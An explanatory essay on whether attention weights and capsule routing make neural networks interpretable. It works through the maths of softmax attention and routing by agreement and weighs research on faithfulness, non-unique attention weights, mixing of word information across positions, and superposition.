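# Do attention, capsule routing and other architectural choices make neural networks more interpretable?

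## How attention and capsule routing work

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights. During training, an algorithm changes the weights a little at a time to bring the network's outputs closer to the desired ones. Because nobody sets the weights by hand and there may be billions of them, the people who built the network usually cannot tell why it gave one output rather than another. Interpretability research tries to find out, often by analysing a network after it has been trained. A simpler hope is to design the network so that some of its parts can be understood from the start.

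Attention and capsule routing are the best-known architectural choices that might make neural networks more interpretable. An attention layer calculates a weight for each word of a sentence, or each region of an image, and uses the weights to take an average. These weights look like a record of what the network used. A capsule network sorts its neurons into groups, each meant to represent one object or part of an object, and calculates how strongly each part connects to each object. Both methods produce numbers between 0 and 1 with every output, without extra computation, so designers expected to read explanations from them.

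It is hard to settle whether anyone can understand a network's reasoning by looking at these parts, because the designer chooses the parts but training determines what they do. The usual training objective rewards correct outputs, and it doesn't measure whether a capsule stands for a nose or whether the word with the largest share of attention was the word that mattered. A network may well reach the same accuracy either way. A doctor who sees that a diagnostic network put most of its weight on a shadow in an X-ray will trust the diagnosis more. If that weight had little to do with the diagnosis, she would have been better off without the explanation.

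A network's *architecture* is its fixed plan of parts and connections, as opposed to the weights it learns in training. An explanation is *faithful* if it reflects what the network actually computed, and *plausible* if people find it convincing. A plausible explanation may not be faithful. For example, a display that highlights the word "terrible" in a negative film review is plausible even if the network ignored that word. *Ablation* means replacing the activity of part of a network with zero, an average or its value on another input, to see how the output changes. In *superposition*, a network stores more concepts than it has neurons, so single neurons respond to unrelated things. This is one reason why interpreting an ordinary network neuron by neuron tends to fail. A *post-hoc method* analyzes a network after training, without changing its design.

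### Attention: scores, softmax, weighted average

A network represents each word of a sentence as a vector, which is a list of numbers. An attention layer takes several of these vectors and returns their weighted average. The network calculates the weights afresh for every input.

The calculation starts with a score for each position, a single number that measures how well the vector at that position matches what the layer is currently computing. Scores can be any size, positive or negative. A function called softmax turns them into shares: it raises the number e to the power of each score, which makes everything positive, and divides by the total, which makes the shares sum to 1. With eⱼ for the score of position j, hⱼ for its vector, αⱼ for its attention weight and c for the output, the layer computes

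αⱼ = exp(eⱼ) / Σₖ exp(eₖ)  and  c = Σⱼ αⱼ hⱼ

Suppose three words have the scores 2, 1 and 0. The exponentials are 7.389, 2.718 and 1, which add up to 11.107, so the attention weights are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. If the words' vectors are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), the output is 0.665 times the first plus 0.245 times the second plus 0.090 times the third, or (0.755, 0.335).

These weights depend only on the differences between scores, so scores of 102, 101 and 100 give exactly the same weights as 2, 1 and 0. A weight of 0.665 can therefore mean a strong match or merely the least bad one. Softmax also never returns exactly zero for a finite score, so every position contributes something. The size of each contribution depends on the length of the vector as well as its weight. If the third vector in the example changes from (1, 1) to (10, 10), the word with the smallest weight adds (0.9, 0.9)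 to the output, more than the other two words together. Brauwers and Frasincar (2022), in *A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning*, describe each weight as a direct indication of how important a vector is relative to the others. This holds only when the vectors have similar lengths, and even then the weight indicates importance to the average, which may differ from importance to the network's final output.

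### From one attention layer to many

Attention entered machine translation as a single layer on top of a recurrent network, which reads a sentence one word at a time and carries forward a vector that summarises what it has read. Earlier translation networks encoded the whole source sentence in one vector of fixed size and translated from that, and they did badly on long sentences. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, kept one vector per source word instead. For each word of the translation, their network uses a small additional network to score every source vector against the current state of the part that writes the output. It then turns the scores into weights with softmax and uses the weighted average of the source vectors to produce the next word. For networks trained on sentences of up to 50 words, this raised the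 BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations, from 17.82 to 26.75.

Bahdanau and his co-authors also plotted the weights as a grid, with English words along one side and French words along the other. Most of the weight fell along the diagonal, as expected for two languages with similar word order. It left the diagonal where the order differs. For "European Economic Area", which becomes "zone économique européenne", the weight went first to "Area", then back to "Economic" and then to "European".

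The grid relates words less directly than it appears to, though. Two recurrent networks, one reading forwards and one backwards, produce the vector for each source word. Bahdanau and colleagues point out that the vector therefore contains information about the whole sentence, with a strong focus on the nearby words, so a large weight on the position of "Area" also gives weight to information about its neighbours.

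Training also did not require the attention weights to match words with their translations. *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation* (2017) compares the attention weights of trained translation systems with the output of a conventional word-alignment program. It reports that attention may settle on alignments that match neither the program's output nor human intuition. As a remedy, the paper suggests supplying word alignments during training and rewarding the network for matching them. The designers built a part that could align words, but whether it did so depended on what training rewarded, which is a small, early case of the general problem.

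Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, removed the recurrent network altogether. Their architecture, the transformer, moves information between positions only by attention, and it underlies today's large language models. In a transformer each position plays several roles at once, so the layer gives it several vectors. It multiplies the position's vector by three learned matrices to obtain a *query*, a *key* and a *value*. The score of position j for position i is the scalar product of i's query with j's key (multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up), and the weights then average the values. With all queries, keys and values stacked into matrices Q, K and V, the layer is

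Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √dₖ) V

where dₖ is the number of entries in a key. The division by √dₖ keeps the scores in a useful range. If the entries of queries and keys are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, their scalar product has variance dₖ, so with 64 entries typical scores would be around 8 in size. Softmax applied to scores that far apart puts nearly all the weight on one position, and Vaswani and colleagues suspected that training then stalls because small changes in the scores hardly alter the output.

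A layer performs *self-attention* when its queries, keys and values all come from the same sequence. For each word, the layer computes a weighted average over the words in that sequence. In the half of the network that produces the output, the designers set the scores of later positions to minus infinity. This gives those positions a weight of zero, so the average for each word excludes the words after it.

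A transformer repeats this calculation many times. Each layer contains several *heads*, which are attention calculations that run side by side with their own query, key and value matrices. The original translation model had eight heads per attention layer, with six layers of self-attention in the half that reads the source sentence and, in the half that writes the translation, six layers of self-attention and six that attend to the source. That makes 144 grids of weights for one sentence pair, compared with one in the recurrent model of 2014. Between the grids and the output, another learned matrix mixes the results of the eight heads, the network adds the mixture to the vector that was already there, and a small ordinary network then transforms the vector at each position. By the fifth layer, the vector at the position of "Area" has taken in information from other positions four times, so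 a weight on that position is not simply a weight on that word. Vaswani and his co-authors designed self-attention for speed and translation quality, but they thought it might also make models more interpretable, and they printed examples of heads whose weights seemed to follow the grammar of a sentence.

### Capsules: vectors that predict other vectors

An ordinary artificial neuron outputs one number. A capsule is a group of neurons that outputs a vector, which as a whole is meant to describe one thing in an image. In *Dynamic Routing Between Capsules* (Sabour, Frosst and Hinton, 2017), the vector's length represents the probability that the thing is present, and its direction represents properties such as pose (position, size and orientation), deformation or texture.

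A probability cannot exceed 1, so the length needs a ceiling. If sⱼ is the total input to capsule j, its output vⱼ is

vⱼ = (‖sⱼ‖² / (1 + ‖sⱼ‖²)) · (sⱼ / ‖sⱼ‖)

where ‖sⱼ‖ is the length of sⱼ. The right-hand factor keeps the direction and the left-hand factor sets the new length. An input of length 0.1 shrinks to about 0.01, one of length 1 becomes 0.5, one of length 3 becomes 0.9, and one of length 10 becomes 0.99. The paper calls this the squashing function.

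What makes capsules unusual is how they combine from layer to layer. Take a capsule that has detected a nose, at a certain place and tilt. If the nose belongs to a face, the face has to be at a matching place and tilt, because the spatial relation between noses and faces is roughly fixed. The network stores that relation as a learned matrix. For each capsule i in one layer and each capsule j in the next, it multiplies i's output uᵢ by a matrix Wᵢⱼ to obtain a *prediction vector*, which later papers usually call a vote:

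ûⱼ|ᵢ = Wᵢⱼ uᵢ

A capsule for a mouth and a capsule for another part, such as a nose, each make a prediction about the face. If the two predictions match, there is probably a face, because vectors with many entries seldom match by chance. *Matrix Capsules with EM Routing* (Hinton, Sabour and Frosst, 2018) explains that a standard neuron compares one incoming vector of activity with a stored vector of weights, while a capsule compares several incoming predictions with one another.

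The capsule in the upper layer, the *parent*, adds up the predictions it receives, each multiplied by a *coupling coefficient* cᵢⱼ, the share of capsule i's output that goes to parent j:

sⱼ = Σᵢ cᵢⱼ ûⱼ|ᵢ

The coupling coefficients come from a softmax over numbers bᵢⱼ, which the literature calls logits:

cᵢⱼ = exp(bᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(bᵢₖ)

The sum in the denominator runs over parents k, so the shares that leave any one capsule add up to 1. The coupling coefficients are not weights in the sense used so far. Training stores the matrices Wᵢⱼ, and the network works out the couplings anew for each image by a short loop called *routing by agreement*:

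1. Set every logit bᵢⱼ to zero, so that each capsule divides its output equally among all parents.
2. Apply softmax to the logits of each capsule to obtain its couplings.
3. For each parent, add up the predictions weighted by the couplings, and squash the result to obtain vⱼ.
4. For each pair, take the scalar product vⱼ · ûⱼ|ᵢ, which is large when the prediction points the same way as the parent's output. Add this *agreement* to the logit bᵢⱼ and go back to step 2.

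With two possible parents, the couplings start at 0.5 each. Suppose the agreements are 0.8 for one parent and 0.1 for the other. The logits become 0.8 and 0.1, their exponentials are 2.226 and 1.105, and the new couplings are 0.668 and 0.332. The better-matched parent now receives more of the capsule's prediction, which pulls that parent's output towards the prediction and tends to raise the agreement on the next pass. Even if the agreements stayed the same, another update would give couplings of 0.802 and 0.198.

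Sabour and colleagues recommend three routing passes because they observed that the logits hardly change by the fifth and that more passes tend to make the network overfit the training images. The first pass uses equal couplings, so three passes allow only two updates, which may not be enough for a clear decision when there are more parents. Their network for handwritten digits has ten parents, one per digit, so each coupling starts at 0.1. An agreement of 0.8 with one digit and 0.1 with each of the other nine would raise the favoured coupling to 0.18 after one update and 0.31 after two. Sharper couplings need larger agreements, which are possible because the squashing function caps the parent's output but not the prediction. The paper describes an active capsule as picking its parent, but the formula guarantees only a weaker preference unless the agreements are large.

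The training of that digit network also leaves open what most of its capsules represent. An ordinary layer detects local features and feeds 1,152 "primary" capsules with eight entries each, which in turn feed ten digit capsules with sixteen entries each. Each pairing of a primary capsule with a digit capsule has its own matrix, making 11,520 in all. The main training objective depends only on the lengths of the digit capsules. It penalises a length below 0.9 for a digit that is in the image and a length above 0.1 for one that is not. A second objective, with a much smaller influence, rewards the network for reconstructing the image from the vector of the correct digit's capsule. Neither objective assigns a meaning to any primary capsule, so if one comes to represent the loop of a 6, it does so because that helped the network recognise or reconstruct digits.

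The larger aim of capsule routing was to build a *parse tree* for each image, a hierarchy that assigns parts to wholes much as a grammar assigns words to phrases. Active capsules would be the nodes, and the couplings would pick out each node's parent. *Why Capsule Neural Networks Do Not Scale* (Mitterreiter, Koch and colleagues, 2023) disputes that trained networks form such trees. It calls the couplings "fuzzy edges", which fits the arithmetic above.

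Later capsule designs kept the iterative routing but changed its details. In 2018, Hinton and his co-authors replaced the vector with a four-by-four matrix for pose and a separate number for presence. Their routing uses expectation-maximisation, a standard statistical method. It treats each parent as a cluster and each vote as a data point, and alternates between fitting the clusters and reassigning the points. Each capsule's shares still start out equal. *Capsules with Inverted Dot-Product Attention Routing* (Tsai, Srivastava and colleagues, 2020) simplified the routing. Its couplings depend only on the latest agreement, not a running total, and all layers update at the same time after a first pass from bottom to top.

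### Which sum equals one

Sabour and her co-authors write that capsule routing can be viewed as "a parallel attention mechanism", in which a capsule attends to some of the active capsules below it and ignores others. *Learning with Capsules*, a survey by De Sousa Ribeiro, Duarte and colleagues (2022), describes the correspondence in detail. A parent capsule's output acts as the query, and the predictions from the capsules below act as both keys and values. In both mechanisms, a scalar product measures how well each key matches the query, softmax converts these scores into weights, and the values are added up using those weights.

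Attention and capsule routing apply the softmax in different directions. Attention normalises over the inputs that a unit receives from, while routing normalises over the parents that a capsule sends to. The table shows the results of both rules on the same scores, for two inputs, A and B, and two outputs, P and Q. Its last column is for a third design, slot attention.

| Connection | Score | Attention | Routing | Slot attention |
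|---|---|---|---|---|
| A to P | 2 | 0.731 | 0.881 | 0.546 |
| B to P | 1 | 0.269 | 0.731 | 0.454 |
| A to Q | 0 | 0.500 | 0.119 | 0.307 |
| B to Q | 0 | 0.500 | 0.269 | 0.693 |

Under attention, the weights into P add up to 1, and so do the weights into Q, even though Q matches neither input well. Under routing, the weights out of A add up to 1, and so do the weights out of B, but P receives a total of 1.612 and Q only 0.388. The two kinds of weight measure different things. The connection from B to P has a weight of 0.269 under attention, because A matches P better than B does, and 0.731 under routing, because B matches P better than it matches Q.

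De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues describe routing and attention as having different built-in assumptions. Routing favours a single parent for each part, and attention favours a single input for each output. Routing doesn't strictly require a single parent, because the softmax only fixes the total, and a capsule can still divide its output 0.5 and 0.5 between two parents. Tsai and his co-authors therefore overstate the constraint when they write that routing is mutually exclusive among parents, so that one part cannot belong to several. The fixed total also means that a capsule that detects a patch of background has to send its output somewhere, even if no parent fits. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs with varied backgrounds, Sabour and her co-authors found that it helped to add a "none-of-the-above" option to the routing softmax.

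Attention and routing also differ in the order of computation. A self-attention layer calculates its weights once, from queries and keys that exist before any averaging, and uses the same three matrices at every position. Routing has no query until it has produced a first version of the parent's output, which depends on the predictions of every capsule below. The coupling between a nose and a face therefore depends on what the capsules for eyes and mouth predicted. This dependence is intentional, but it means that no coupling has a meaning on its own.

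Later work combines the two ideas. *Information Aggregation for Multi-Head Attention with Routing-by-Agreement* (2019) treats the heads of a transformer as capsules and routes their outputs to a new set of capsules, instead of mixing them with the usual matrix. Slot attention, which researchers use to separate the objects in a scene, normalises in both directions. Its "slots" are vectors that compete for the patches of an image. *When Slots Compete* (2026) describes this competition as a softmax over slots, which makes the weights of each patch add up to 1. Each slot then divides the weights it has received by their total, a step that *Understanding Clustering in Slot Attention via Particle Dynamics* (2026) writes as a weighted mean. In the last column of the table, Q now takes 0.693 of its content from B and 0.307 from A, although it matches both equally badly, because P matches A better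 than it matches B and so takes a larger share of A's weight.

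## The case that built-in structure can be read directly

Most methods for explaining a neural network add a separate calculation to the network's own. A researcher might delete a word and measure how the output changes, or calculate how sensitive the output is to each pixel. Both results are estimates and can be wrong. An attention weight, however, is part of the network's own calculation. If a network multiplied the vector for "terrible" by 0.6 and the vector for "the" by 0.02, anyone who reads those two numbers can see a step the network actually performed.

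In a text classifier with one attention layer, the output layer receives only the weighted average, so a position with a weight near zero can hardly influence the result unless its vector is very long. Training strengthens the argument because it adjusts the attention layer together with the layers around it, and the rest of the network comes to depend on the attention weights.

An attention weight on an image region shows where to look, but not what the network detected there. A capsule is supposed to supply that information too. Its length should indicate whether a nose is present, its direction how the nose is tilted, and its couplings which face the nose belongs to. If trained capsules worked this way, a person could read a short, structured description of the image from them.

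The people who designed these architectures mostly had other aims, and they claimed less for readability than later authors did.

### What the designers of attention wanted

Bahdanau and colleagues introduced attention to improve the translation of long sentences. They first showed that their network, trained on sentences of up to 50 words, had no decline in translation quality even on sentences of 50 words or more. They then presented grids of attention weights as "an intuitive way to inspect" the alignment between the two languages.

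"Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate" shows four grids of attention weights, one for an arbitrary sentence and three for sentences drawn at random from test sentences of 10 to 20 words with no unknown words. Random selection guards against flattering examples, but three sentences are a small sample, and the 20-word limit excluded the long sentences that the network was built to handle.

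One grid of attention weights is a good argument for reading them. The network translated "the man" as "l'homme". The French article can be "le", "la", "les" or "l'", depending on the noun that follows. A conventional alignment pairs "the" with "l'" and hides this dependence, whereas the network's weights for "l'" fell on both "the" and "man". A person who knows French can see from the grid how the noun might have determined the article. She can't be sure that the network used the weight on "man", because the vector at "the" already carries information about its neighbours and might have been enough to choose the article.

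*Show, Attend and Tell* (Xu, Ba and colleagues, 2015) applied attention to image captioning. For each word, the network calculates weights over the regions of the image. Like Bahdanau and his co-authors, Xu and colleagues wanted better output, and they reported the best results to date on three collections of captioned photographs. But they gave more emphasis to readability. They listed the ability to visualise what the model "sees" as an advantage of attention, and their abstract describes the model as learning to fix its gaze on salient objects while it generates the corresponding words. The comparison with human gaze is appealing but somewhat overstated, since a softmax average gives every region of the image some weight.

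Vaswani and colleagues, who designed the transformer, were more cautious and mentioned interpretability only as a possible "side benefit" of self-attention. They justified self-attention by the computation needed per layer, how much of it can run in parallel, and the number of steps information needs to travel between distant words. They concluded from the examples they printed that individual heads learn different tasks, but they did not test whether a head that appears to follow grammar contributes to the grammar of the translation.

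### An explanation, if not the only one

By 2019 researchers were using attention weights to explain outputs in many applications, including a system that assigns medical codes to clinical notes. Jain and Wallace objected in *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), after finding that they could often replace a trained classifier's attention weights with very different ones and get nearly the same output. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019) with the most careful defence of reading attention.

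Wiegreffe and Pinter defend attention partly by pointing to where its weights come from. Jain and Wallace changed the weights for one text at a time and left the rest of the network as it was. In a working network, a trained component calculates the weights, and the other layers are trained along with it. Wiegreffe and Pinter therefore argue that substituted weights are a rival account of what the network did only if someone can train a network that produces them.

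Wiegreffe and Pinter also argue that a second explanation does not make the first one false. Suppose a classifier of film reviews has reduced each word to a single number, with 0.9 for "brilliant", 0.9 for "moving" and 0.1 for "film", and that its output is the weighted average. Attention weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 give 0.54 + 0.27 + 0.01 = 0.82. Weights of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1 also give 0.82. Real reviews allow many more such alternatives, because the average review in one of the data sets has 179 tokens (words or pieces of words) and the classifier reduces them all to one score. Jain and Wallace see the existence of the second set of weights as a reason not to use the first as an explanation. Wiegreffe and Pinter answer that the network did calculate the first set, so it is still one explanation, though not the only one.

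This reply seems right, but it limits what anyone can conclude from the weights. In the example, a reader can correctly report that "brilliant" contributed 0.54 to the score and "moving" 0.27, but not that the review was rated positive because the network gave more weight to "brilliant" than to "moving", since the reverse weighting gives the same score.

Wiegreffe and Pinter call what remains partial transparency. They take the idea from the machine-learning researcher Zachary Lipton, who considers a model transparent in one sense if a specific part of it corresponds to something a person can understand. Attention meets this standard because it produces an easily understood weighting of the network's internal vectors, even if no one understands how the layers below produced those vectors.

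Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that a stricter standard of explanation would change the verdict. If explaining a prediction means understanding how the whole network gets from input to output, then a network that can produce several very different sets of attention weights for the same prediction fails that standard. On that reading, they say, Jain and Wallace's demand for a unique explanation makes sense. If an explanation only has to be plausible, it need not be unique, but someone has to ask people whether they find the weights convincing, which Jain and Wallace had not done. Wiegreffe and Pinter's own experiments also found alternative weights for some tasks, which they conclude should give pause to anyone who looks to attention for "one true, faithful interpretation".

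### What the designers of capsules wanted

Capsule research used the language of readable structure from the start. In 2017, Sabour and colleagues wrote that for each glance at an image, a parse tree is carved out of a fixed network, as a sculptor carves a figure from rock. However, they introduced this as an assumption about vision and argued for capsules on other grounds.

The main argument for capsules was about viewpoint. A convolutional network, the standard design for images, applies the same small detectors at every position, so it can recognise a digit that has moved. It has no built-in way to handle a digit that has been rotated, stretched or skewed. Its designers can add detectors or training images for every combination of these changes, but the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of kinds of change. Ten settings each for rotation, size and skew give 1,000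 combinations. Capsules avoid this problem because the matrix that relates a part to its whole stays the same when the viewpoint changes.

The experiments measured how accurately the networks recognized digits. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, the capsule network misclassified 0.25% of the test images, against 0.39% for a convolutional network. Sabour and her co-authors then trained another pair of networks on digits they had shifted but not otherwise altered, and tested both on slightly distorted ones. The capsule network got 79% right and the convolutional network 66%, although the two had scored almost equally on undistorted digits. On pairs of digits printed over each other, with bounding boxes that overlapped by 80% on average, the capsule network's error rate was 5.2%, against 8.1% for the convolutional network. These results support the argument about viewpoint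 and overlap. The experiments did not test whether a person can understand the network, and Sabour and her co-authors did not offer that as a reason to use it.

### Changing one number at a time

The same paper nevertheless contains the demonstration that convinced many people capsules are readable. It uses the decoder, a three-layer network that reconstructs the images during training. The decoder receives only the correct digit's vector of sixteen numbers, so that vector has to encode whatever distinguishes one handwritten 6 from another.

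To find out what each number represents, the researchers fed an image to the network and took the vector of the correct digit's capsule. They changed one of its sixteen entries in steps of 0.05, from −0.25 to 0.25, and had the decoder draw the result each time. Changing some entries made the strokes thicker, and changing others skewed the digit. Some entries affected only part of the digit. For example, one changed the length of the upper stroke of a 6, and another changed the size of its loop. One entry almost always controlled the width of the digit.

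The result is striking because nobody had specified that one entry should represent width. However, people named the entries after looking at the pictures, and Sabour and her co-authors report that some entries mix several global changes. The demonstration did not include an ordinary network with a decoder, so it can't show that the readable entries came from the capsule design. Later experiments made that comparison.

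The demonstration also doesn't show why the network chose a particular digit, which is what most people want to know about a classifier. The network makes that choice by comparing the lengths of the ten vectors, while the direction of the winning vector describes how someone wrote the digit. The demonstration covers only the ten capsules in the last layer, and the training labels had already determined which digit each one represents. It leaves out the 1,152 capsules below them, which would have to be the parts in any parse tree.

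The paper comes closer to explaining a decision when it shows an error. The network had misclassified a 5 as a 3, and the researchers had the decoder draw the image from each of the two capsules. They say the two drawings explain how the model confused the digits. It is useful that a person can see that the original lies somewhere between the drawings, but this only shows that the input was ambiguous.

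### Relevance path by agreement

Some post-hoc methods work backwards from a network's output, layer by layer, to estimate how much each neuron contributed. In *Improved Explainability of Capsule Networks*, Shahroudnejad, Mohammadi and Plataniotis (2018) argued that a capsule network makes this backward pass unnecessary. Routing strengthens the couplings of capsules that agree and weakens the others, so by the time the network has an answer, the strong couplings already form a path from the parts to the answer, which they called the *relevance path by agreement*. They had in mind medical decisions and self-driving cars, where a single error can be catastrophic.

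Their best illustration is a face that the network rejects. Five capsules for facial parts are long, which means the parts are present, but the capsule for the face is short. An ordinary classifier would return only a low score for "face". Here the part capsules' predictions about the face point in different directions, so a person can conclude that the parts are in the wrong arrangement. That would explain the rejection in a way that attention weights cannot.

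The argument depends on the couplings becoming sharp, and Shahroudnejad and her co-authors assert that the couplings of irrelevant capsules approach zero. Three routing passes produce couplings that sharp only if the agreements are large. Their paper also misdescribes the rule, saying that the couplings into each parent add up to 1, as in attention. A coupling of 0.8 means that the part sends most of its output to that parent, but under their description it would mean that the part supplies most of what the parent receives.

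The face was only an illustration, and the experiments used handwritten digits. The researchers gave each digit capsule two entries instead of sixteen. Varying these entries for three sample digits changed thickness and shape at the same time. When the researchers plotted the two entries for all test images, some digits overlapped, such as 1 with 7 and 3 with 5. Among the images the network misclassified in a set of 1,000 test images, the correct digit had the second-longest vector in every case but one, where it had the third-longest. This ranking can help a person check a doubtful answer, but any classifier that scores every class provides one. The experiments did not trace a relevance path through the couplings of a trained network.

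### Interpretability as a selling point

Surveys soon treated the readability of capsules as established. Zhang and Zhu (2018), in *Visual Interpretability for Deep Learning*, placed capsule networks in a chapter on networks whose middle layers "are no longer a black box but have clear semantic meanings". They cited the digit experiments as evidence, writing that a capsule there encoded a specific semantic concept. These capsules were the ten in the last layer, and the concept was the label that training had assigned to each. They also described two ways to measure whether a unit in a convolutional network represents an object part, but reported no such measurement for capsules.

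Papers still make this claim, sometimes when the original reason for it no longer applies. In *Capsule Network–Based Multimodal Fusion for Mortgage Risk Assessment from Unstructured Data Sources*, Tavakoli, Chandra and Bravo (2025) predict which Dutch mortgages will run into trouble from news articles, the emotional tone of the news, and elevation maps of the neighbourhood. Their model routes capsules separately within each kind of data, then calculates a weight for each kind. They say the model provides "a transparent form of interpretability", but they also state that their capsules do not represent physical parts and wholes, and that routing only amplifies signals that point in the same direction.

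Routing did seem to help the predictions of Tavakoli and colleagues' model. The full model reached an AUC of 0.692 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), which fell to 0.663 when they replaced routing with a plain average. But they attribute the model's transparency largely to processing each kind of data separately, which lets a lender see how much weight the news received. A model without capsules could be built in the same way. Even that weight is hard to interpret, because it applies to a score for how closely two streams of news agree, and the score does not show whether they point towards default or repayment. To show what the model uses in the maps, they used Grad-CAM, a post-hoc method that colours the regions of an image that most influenced the output. They describe the resulting pictures as informal evidence.

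In *Multiple Additive Neural Networks for Structured and Unstructured Data*, Mohr and Frochte (2026) combine many small networks into one predictor and use capsule networks for images. They write that the entries of each class capsule describe attributes of the class, and that this makes the network's decisions more interpretable. Their image benchmark compares accuracy, and on MNIST their method scored 99.1%, compared with 96.6% for a single capsule network. They switched off reconstruction for this benchmark, which removed both the training objective that encourages the entries to describe the digit's appearance and the decoder that lets people see what each entry does.

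## The case that a structure explains nothing until it is tested

Sceptics accept that a network multiplies its vectors by its attention weights, but they doubt that those weights justify a statement such as "the model called this review negative because of the word 'waste'". They see the designer's name for a part as a guess about what the part will do after training, which needs to be tested. They have four reasons to expect such guesses to fail, and defenders of readable structure have a decent answer to each.

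### Training rewards the answer

A neural module network looks like one of the most readable designs. It turns a sentence into a small program and runs it on an image, using a separate trained module for each step. To check "All the dogs are black", the program finds the dogs, filters for the black ones, counts both groups and compares the counts. But training usually corrects only the final true-or-false answer, and the network can get that right while its modules do the wrong jobs. For example, the module for finding may also do some of the filtering.

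*Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks* (Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues, 2020) measured how well modules do the jobs they are named for. For 536 examples, experts drew boxes around the objects each module should have returned. The researchers compared these with the modules' actual outputs using F1, a score from 0 (no match) to 1 (perfect match). The best possible score was 0.89, because the network had to choose from a fixed set of boxes that missed some objects. Their most accurate module network scored 0.11. It still judged 71.2% of the sentences correctly, against 71.7% for a network without modules, so its accuracy did not reveal the problem. In one case the finding module returned meaningless values for most boxes, but the counting module still gave the right count, three. The counting module had direct access to the image features, so it could do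 the other modules' work.

Capsules may be a similar case. Mitterreiter and colleagues argue that trained capsule networks do not form parse trees, and that this is why nobody has made the original design work on larger data sets.

An obvious remedy is to train the modules to do what their names suggest. Subramanian and colleagues gave the network a simpler counting module that could not see the image features, trained the finding and filtering modules on labelled objects beforehand, and kept each module from seeing the words it was not supposed to use. The score rose sharply to 0.47, still only about half of what was possible, while accuracy fell modestly to 68.7%. The improvement also depended on having labels for the intermediate steps. The finding module scored 0.71 on dogs, which are common in the data, and 0.05 on safety pins. The training helped, but the need for it shows that the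 structure alone was not enough.

### A position is not a word

A weight on the position of "waste" applies to a vector that mixes that word with others, sometimes heavily. Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, studied recurrent classifiers whose final score is a weighted average of the scores that each position would produce alone. In a network that sorts news articles into business and world news, these single-position predictions gave the class an average probability of 0.887. Most words in an article reveal little about its topic, so the vectors at their positions must have picked up the topic from other words. Highlighting such a word for its large weight is misleading, because the weight applies to a summary of the article.

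This may also be why attention so often falls on commas and full stops. In *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models*, Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues (2020) found that punctuation made up 11.0% of the tokens in a set of Yelp reviews but received 28.6% of the attention.

Defenders can answer that mixing is a matter of degree. Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, traced the contributions of input words through BERT, a transformer that reads text. A word's contribution to the vector at its own position shrank from layer to layer but usually remained the largest, and most of the added context came from nearby words. This partly supports the defenders, although the largest of fifty contributions can still be a small share of the total.

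Training can also limit the mixing. Tutek and Šnajder attribute it to the classification task, which doesn't require a network to preserve the identity of each word. They added a training penalty for distance between the vector at a position and the vector of the word itself. In the news classifier, the average single-position probability fell from 0.887 to 0.615, while the F1 score for classification fell only from 95.9% to 95.0%. Randomly shuffling the attention weights then lowered the original network's score by 3.9 points and the penalised network's by 14.6, so the weights mattered much more in the penalised network. They nevertheless warn that the result is "by no means" foolproof.

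### Different weights, same output

Suppose a classifier reduces three words to the values 1.00, 0.98 and 1.02 and outputs their weighted average. Weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 give an output of 1.000, and weights of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8 give 1.014. A picture of the weights would highlight the first word in one case and the third in the other, though the prediction is almost the same. If the values were 2, 0 and −1, the same change in weights would move the output from 1.5 to −0.6.

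Working backwards from the output shows how informative the weights are in each case. With the first set of values, an output of exactly 1.000 only requires the second and third weights to be equal, so the first weight could be anything between 0 and 1. With the second set, an output of 1.5 requires a first weight between 0.75 and 0.83. Different weights could still produce that output, but they would all support roughly the same explanation.

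Recurrent classifiers tend to resemble the first case. Mohankumar and colleagues measured how closely the vectors in a text point in the same direction, on a scale where 1 means all parallel. The averages ranged from 0.43 to 0.77 across data sets, while randomly oriented vectors scored much lower, in some cases close to 0. A weighted average of nearly parallel vectors is much the same whatever the weights, which helps to explain Jain and Wallace's result.

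It also suggests training the vectors to differ as a remedy. When Mohankumar and colleagues penalised similarity between the vectors, the similarity measure fell from 0.69 to 0.08 on a set of film reviews, while accuracy fell only from 89.5% to 88.5%. Their networks also became sensitive to shuffling of the attention weights, as they should be if the weights are to explain anything.

Wiegreffe and Pinter count alternative attention weights only if a trained network produces them, so they trained a second network to match the original's predictions with weights as different as possible. They then supplied each set of weights to a simpler network that looks at each word separately. This network did better with the original weights, which suggests that they contained information about useful words that the substitutes lacked. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information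 Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports that the same training method failed to produce different weights for question answering and for judging whether one sentence follows from another. That is a reason not to generalise from classifiers to every task, although one failed search doesn't prove that no alternatives exist.

Brunner and colleagues proved that different attention weights in a transformer can produce the same output. An attention head in BERT produces 64 numbers per position. If the text has 100 tokens, the head needs 100 weights for each position. The output supplies 64 equations, and the rule that the weights sum to 1 supplies one more, which leaves at least 35 independent ways to change the weights without changing the output. Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021), in *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification*, object that the proof leaves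 out how a head calculates its weights. The weights come from queries and keys that also have only 64 entries each, so a head cannot produce every grid of weights that would fit the output. This rules out some alternatives, but Bhardwaj and colleagues agree that the weights are still not always unique. They propose shorter keys or longer value vectors to make alternatives rarer.

### Several concepts in one unit

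The last objection applies even if a part does its named job and its weights matter. Suppose a layer with two neurons has to represent three things: a wheel as (1, 0), a window as (0, 1) and a clock face as (0.7, 0.7). Someone who sees the first neuron respond to wheels may call it the wheel neuron. But a reading of 0.7 could mean either a faint wheel or a clear clock face, and telling them apart requires the second neuron. Even reading both neurons isn't enough if a faint wheel and a faint window appear together, because they also add up to (0.7, 0.7). This kind of superposition can work when the network's concepts seldom occur together.

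Neither attention nor capsules prevent a network from storing several concepts in the same neurons. An attention weight multiplies a whole vector, so it doesn't show which of the concepts stored in that vector the next layer used. A capsule called "nose" is still a group of neurons, and after training it may also represent other things.

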